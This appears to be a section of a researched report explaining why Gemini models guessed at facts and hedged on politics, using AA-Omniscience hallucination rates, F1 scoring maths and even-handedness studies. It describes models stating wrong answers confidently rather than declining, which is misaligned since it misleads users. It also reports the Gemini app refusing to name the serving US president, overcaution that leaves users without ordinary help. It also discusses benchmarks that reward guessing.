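The best measurements come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in fields such as law, health and software. Each question has one short answer, such as the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The model cannot search the web. Before each question, the testers tell it to answer only if it is confident and that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one.

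A second AI model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports this rate as 91% for that model. The model got 54 questions in 100 right, answered about 42 wrongly, and declined or partly answered only about four. The 91% is the share of wrong answers among the 46 questions it didn't get right, not among all its answers.

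The table shows how several models handled 100 questions. Artificial Analysis published some of the numbers. The rest are calculated from those and could be off by a few points.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original test** | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% |
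| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 40 | 7 | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 | 42 | 4 | 91% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 | 15% |
| **Version 1.1** | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

The 2025 results fit the description of Gemini as overconfident about facts. Jackson and colleagues placed Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models with broad knowledge that guessed too often. Gemini 3 Pro then took first place overall. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes its lead mainly to accuracy, as it was no better than its competitors at indicating when it lacked an answer.

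Gemini 4 Argon reversed this. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of any leading model. It gave about 34 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Flash, and only four fewer right ones. If the two models learned the same facts, Argon declined about 38 questions per 100 that Gemini 3 Flash answered, and only about one in ten of those answers was right. That would mean Argon mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. This is a rough estimate, because the two models probably learned different facts.

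The larger Gemini 4 Carbon guesses slightly more. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 11% for it, compared with 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Version 1.1 of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, so its results are not comparable with the earlier ones. Argon's fall from 15% to 4% between the two versions therefore doesn't show that Google improved it in October. Memorised questions are also unlikely to explain the low rates, because scores on the public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points on average across the 86 models in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

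Argon reached paying subscribers of the Gemini app on 13 October 2026, and Google was still limiting Carbon to selected users at the end of that month. For most of the period when raters spoke to reporters, people were using models that guessed much more than either of these.

### What a hallucination rate leaves out

AA-Omniscience measures whether a model answers, not how sure it sounds, so its results are good evidence about abstention but weaker evidence about assertiveness. "*Moonwalker* came out in 1983" and "I think *Moonwalker* came out in 1983" would both count as incorrect. A model that hedged every guess could therefore have the same hallucination rate as one that never showed doubt.

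They also provide little evidence about calibration in the strict sense, because the models do not give a probability that their answers are right. Argon's low rate shows that it chooses sensibly when to answer and when to decline, but not that answers it labelled "90% sure" would be right 90% of the time.

The test questions are much harder than most questions people ask. Artificial Analysis wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tried them on models from several companies to make sure they were difficult enough. Google's memory test, part of the FACTS Leaderboard, starts from facts that many users have shown interest in, but Cheng and colleagues kept only the questions that were challenging for models. Users who ask easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, will hardly ever see the problem that these tests measure.

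Artificial Analysis tested the developer models without tools, whereas the Gemini app can search the web. Searching should reduce wrong answers about obscure facts, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing if the app cites a page that doesn't support it.

Google researchers built another test, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), from 1,000 short questions in an OpenAI test called SimpleQA, some of whose official answers were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the best result, with an F1 score of 55.6. This score combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. If *n* is the number of questions, *c* the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones, then

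F1 = 2*c* / (*n* + *c* + *i*).

F1 penalises wrong guesses only mildly. An extra attempt with a chance *q* of being right adds, on average, 2*q* to F1's numerator and 1 to its denominator, so it raises the score if *q* is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 55.6, guessing raises a model's score when the guess has more than about a 28% chance of being right. Gemini's first place on this test is therefore compatible with its high rate of guessing on AA-Omniscience.

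### Balance on political questions

"Guarded about opinions" could mean that Gemini treats both sides alike, adds caveats or opposing views, or refuses to answer. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of even-handedness that used 1,350 pairs of political prompts. One prompt in a pair might ask for the case for stricter gun laws, and the other for the case against. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and well argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, ahead of Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. Anthropic considered the differences among the top models small. Because Anthropic competes with Google and used its own model as the judge, a high score for Gemini is more believable than a low one would have been.

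The same test offers less support for the idea that Gemini hedges heavily. Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers, so Gemini must have done so in fewer than half. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%. But many of the prompts asked for one side of an argument, so a model that left out opposing views was only doing as the user asked. Gemini might include more viewpoints when a user asks what it thinks.

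Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, but saw less slant in Google's than in any other company's. The study measured how neutral answers seemed rather than how much they hedged, and a short factual answer could seem neutral without any caveats.

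The clearest case of caution is the Gemini app's handling of elections. In March 2024 Google confirmed that it was restricting which election questions Gemini would answer. A year later, TechCrunch found that the app still declined to answer many political questions and sometimes would not name the serving US president and vice president. Nobody disputes who holds those offices, so the app was avoiding a subject rather than reacting to doubt or disagreement. Anthropic's test would probably have missed this, because restrictions in the app need not apply to the developer models.

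*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often chatbots warned users that they could not replace a doctor. Across the language models tested, the share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. Google's models generally included more disclaimers than others did, so Gemini may have been more guarded about health than its competitors, even as the industry as a whole became less so.

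A disclaimer is also a poor substitute for the right caveat. "Consult a doctor" applies equally to every medical answer, so it would not have warned the invented patient with Brugada syndrome that the danger was flecainide.

### Google's neutrality policy

Company policy is the simplest explanation for Gemini's hedging on matters of opinion. Google had asked for neutral answers since February 2023, and it trained the first Gemini models not to take sides on controversial subjects. A chatbot trained this way would set out both sides of a political argument even if every rater privately preferred a clear verdict.

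Raters could still have carried out the policy. If the guidelines told them to mark down answers that took sides, their ratings would train the chatbot to be neutral, but Google would have chosen that style. The raters' deadlines and lack of expertise matter much less here, because a rater can quickly see whether an answer endorses a candidate.

The policy doesn't explain why Gemini guessed at facts, because a neutral chatbot can say "I don't know when that film came out" without favouring anyone.

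### Confident errors from the start

When Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, Hsiao and Collins wrote in the company's announcement that models like the one behind Bard can give false information "while presenting it confidently". In their example, Bard got the scientific name of the ZZ plant wrong when asked to suggest easy indoor plants.

The admission shows that the fault existed at launch, but not what caused it. One likely cause is the first stage of training, which involves no raters. Gardening websites state plant names plainly, and hardly any page says that its writer doesn't know one. A model trained to continue such text will give a name in the same tone whether or not it has learned the right one.

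Kalai and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, develop this argument mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model has little chance of reliably learning a fact that follows no pattern, such as a stranger's date of birth, if the fact appears only once in the training text. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model that has been through only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

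This explains why a model makes mistakes, but not why it answers when it could decline. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", as it did for Gemini 4. Kalai and colleagues offer a separate explanation for why companies so often failed to teach models this.

### Tests that reward a guess

Most AI benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who fills in every blank on an exam, and argue that models keep guessing because companies compete on these scores.

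Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance *q* of being right then gains by answering only if

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *q* > *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. AA-Omniscience deducts one point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

| Scoring rule | A guess pays if its chance of being right is above |
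|---|---|
| Share of questions answered correctly | 0% |
| F1, for a model that scores 55.6 | 28% |
| AA-Omniscience (one point off) | 50% |
| Nine points off | 90% |

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing the right answer to each of 100 questions. If it guesses every time, it will on average gain 30 points on a simple accuracy test and lose 40 on AA-Omniscience. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that it was better than a model that declined to answer.

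Gemini 3's results look like the product of the accuracy test, because the model led on correct answers and guessed at nearly everything else. The later change is also consistent with the argument. AA-Omniscience has since become one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, which gives companies a reason to reduce wrong guesses. But Anthropic and OpenAI compete in the same ranking, and their leading models still had hallucination rates of about 50% in October 2026. The incentive may have encouraged Google to act, but companies respond to it differently.

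A penalty can also be too easy to avoid. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an overall score of zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested. Argon is far from that extreme, but on version 1.1 it fully answers only about half the questions. Someone who wants a probable answer to check for themselves might do better with GPT-6 Astra.

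Hurried raters can create the same incentive to guess as benchmarks do, but a benchmark has an answer key, so a wrong guess at least scores lower than a right one.

### Public votes

User votes on the website Chatbot Arena give companies another reason to care about style. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it advertised that the model led the site's ranking by a significant margin.

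Companies have been able to tune their models for these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some could test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google had received about 19% of all the data collected on the site and OpenAI about 20%, enough for either company to learn what voters like and train its models to provide it.

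Most voters can judge an answer only by reading it, so a convincing mistake can win a vote just as it can win a rushed comparison at GlobalLogic. The two influences would therefore look much the same in the finished chatbot. But there is only circumstantial evidence that Google trained Gemini to sound surer in order to win votes. Google had access to votes and was proud of a high ranking.

Chatbot Arena opened in spring 2023, after Bard's launch, so it cannot explain Bard's first confident errors. It could have helped such errors persist in later models.

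### Automatic raters and system instructions

Automatic raters can make a chatbot more or less likely to guess, depending on what information they are given. The marking model in AA-Omniscience, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, is given the correct answer and has a separate category for questions the chatbot did not attempt. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its marks agreed best with those of people. If Google used a similar system in training, that system could reward Gemini for declining a question without needing a human rater who knew the subject.

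An automatic rater without an answer key may do the opposite, as the reward models did when they scored direct wrong answers above hedged ones. Google's documents do not show how its own automatic raters scored expressions of doubt.

A company can also change a chatbot's style with system instructions placed before the user's message. These need no raters and can take effect in a day. In a similar test, Westwood and colleagues instructed models to take a neutral stance. The answers then expressed more ambivalence, and readers found them more neutral. A one-sentence instruction from Google could therefore explain much of Gemini's caution on politics.

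Instructions affect guessing less than they affect balance. AA-Omniscience gave every model the same instruction to answer only when confident, yet Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91% and Gemini 4 Argon had one of 15%. An instruction to be balanced specifies what to write, but an instruction to admit ignorance works only if the model can detect when it lacks the answer and has learned to act on that, which depends on training.

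Google also treats style as a product feature. It announced "more direct answers", less repetition and fewer clichés as deliberate improvements in Gemini 4 Argon (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*). Directness could mean fewer caveats, or simply putting the answer before the background. The same model declines far more factual questions than its predecessors, which is compatible with being more direct when it does answer.

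### Did the errors come before the working conditions?

Bard's best-known mistake appeared in Google's advertisement for it on 6 February 2023. Bard said, without expressing any doubt, that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, although a European telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004.

That was 22 months before the rule against skipping, which could at most have strengthened an existing habit.

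The deadlines are harder to rule out, because contract staff had begun work on Google's chatbot in January 2023. But a few weeks of ratings are unlikely to have created the fault, because LaMDA, the model behind the first Bard, already made up facts before Google trained it on corrections. At most, Appen's deadlines could have left such errors uncorrected as Google trained later versions.

If the skip rule made Gemini more assertive, the models Google trained after 2024 should guess more than earlier ones. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 91% seems consistent with this, but there is no equally good measurement from before the rule, because Artificial Analysis introduced its test only in November 2025. Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 also differ from earlier models in size, training data and the use of automated rewards, any of which could have changed how often they guessed.

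The rater explanation also has trouble accounting for Gemini 4. The model's hallucination rate fell sharply, but no report suggests that Google had first let raters skip tasks again or given them longer deadlines. GlobalLogic had laid off many of its raters by then, which may have reduced the weight of hurried ratings. But Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, four months after the August layoffs, still guessed at nearly everything. A change in how Google trained or rewarded the model seems a more likely cause than a change in the workforce.

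The raters' working conditions may have influenced earlier models, but even if Google was still collecting poor ratings, they did not force Gemini 4 to guess.

### Do other companies' chatbots behave the same way?

Google's competitors also trained their models on the judgements of contract workers. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 people through the freelance site Upwork and Scale AI, which later supplied Google. In the union's survey, American data workers at many companies, not only Google's suppliers, complained about time and training. If this kind of rating work produces confident errors, they should appear in other chatbots too.

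Other companies' models also had high hallucination rates. GPT-5's was 81%, close to Gemini 3 Pro's, and Grok 4's was 64%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions grew from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 afterwards. Human ratings were only part of that post-training, so the result supports the general idea that learning from people's preferences can damage calibration, but it gives no reason to single out Google's deadlines or its rule against skipping.

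But the models also differ widely. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, knew the answer to only 16% of the questions in the original AA-Omniscience test, yet its hallucination rate was 26%, less than a third of GPT-5's. Nobody has compared the deadlines and instructions of Anthropic's raters with those of Google's, so better working conditions could in principle explain part of the difference.

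Comparisons within one company are more informative, because its suppliers and methods probably change less from one model to the next. OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model declined to answer 1% of the questions in SimpleQA and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a newer model with similar accuracy, declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Google's models changed similarly from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4. Both companies sharply reduced guessing within about a year, though their newer models gave slightly fewer correct answers.

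The trend is not consistent. Claude 4.1 Opus had one of the lowest hallucination rates of 2025, at about 49%. In 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 answered far more questions correctly but guessed at roughly 69% of the rest. The two results come from different versions of the test, and the questions left in the newer one are harder. Still, nothing suggests that Anthropic's raters became more hurried in the meantime, and a developer may accept more wrong answers to get more right ones.

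The comparison of how models handle opinions points more firmly to policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and the Claude models all scored above 90% for even-handedness, while Llama 4 scored 66%, although Meta could hire raters from much the same labour market. Google's election restrictions were one company's decision about one product. If raters had preferred balanced answers, Gemini would have presented both candidates fairly, but that preference would hardly have stopped the app from naming the president.
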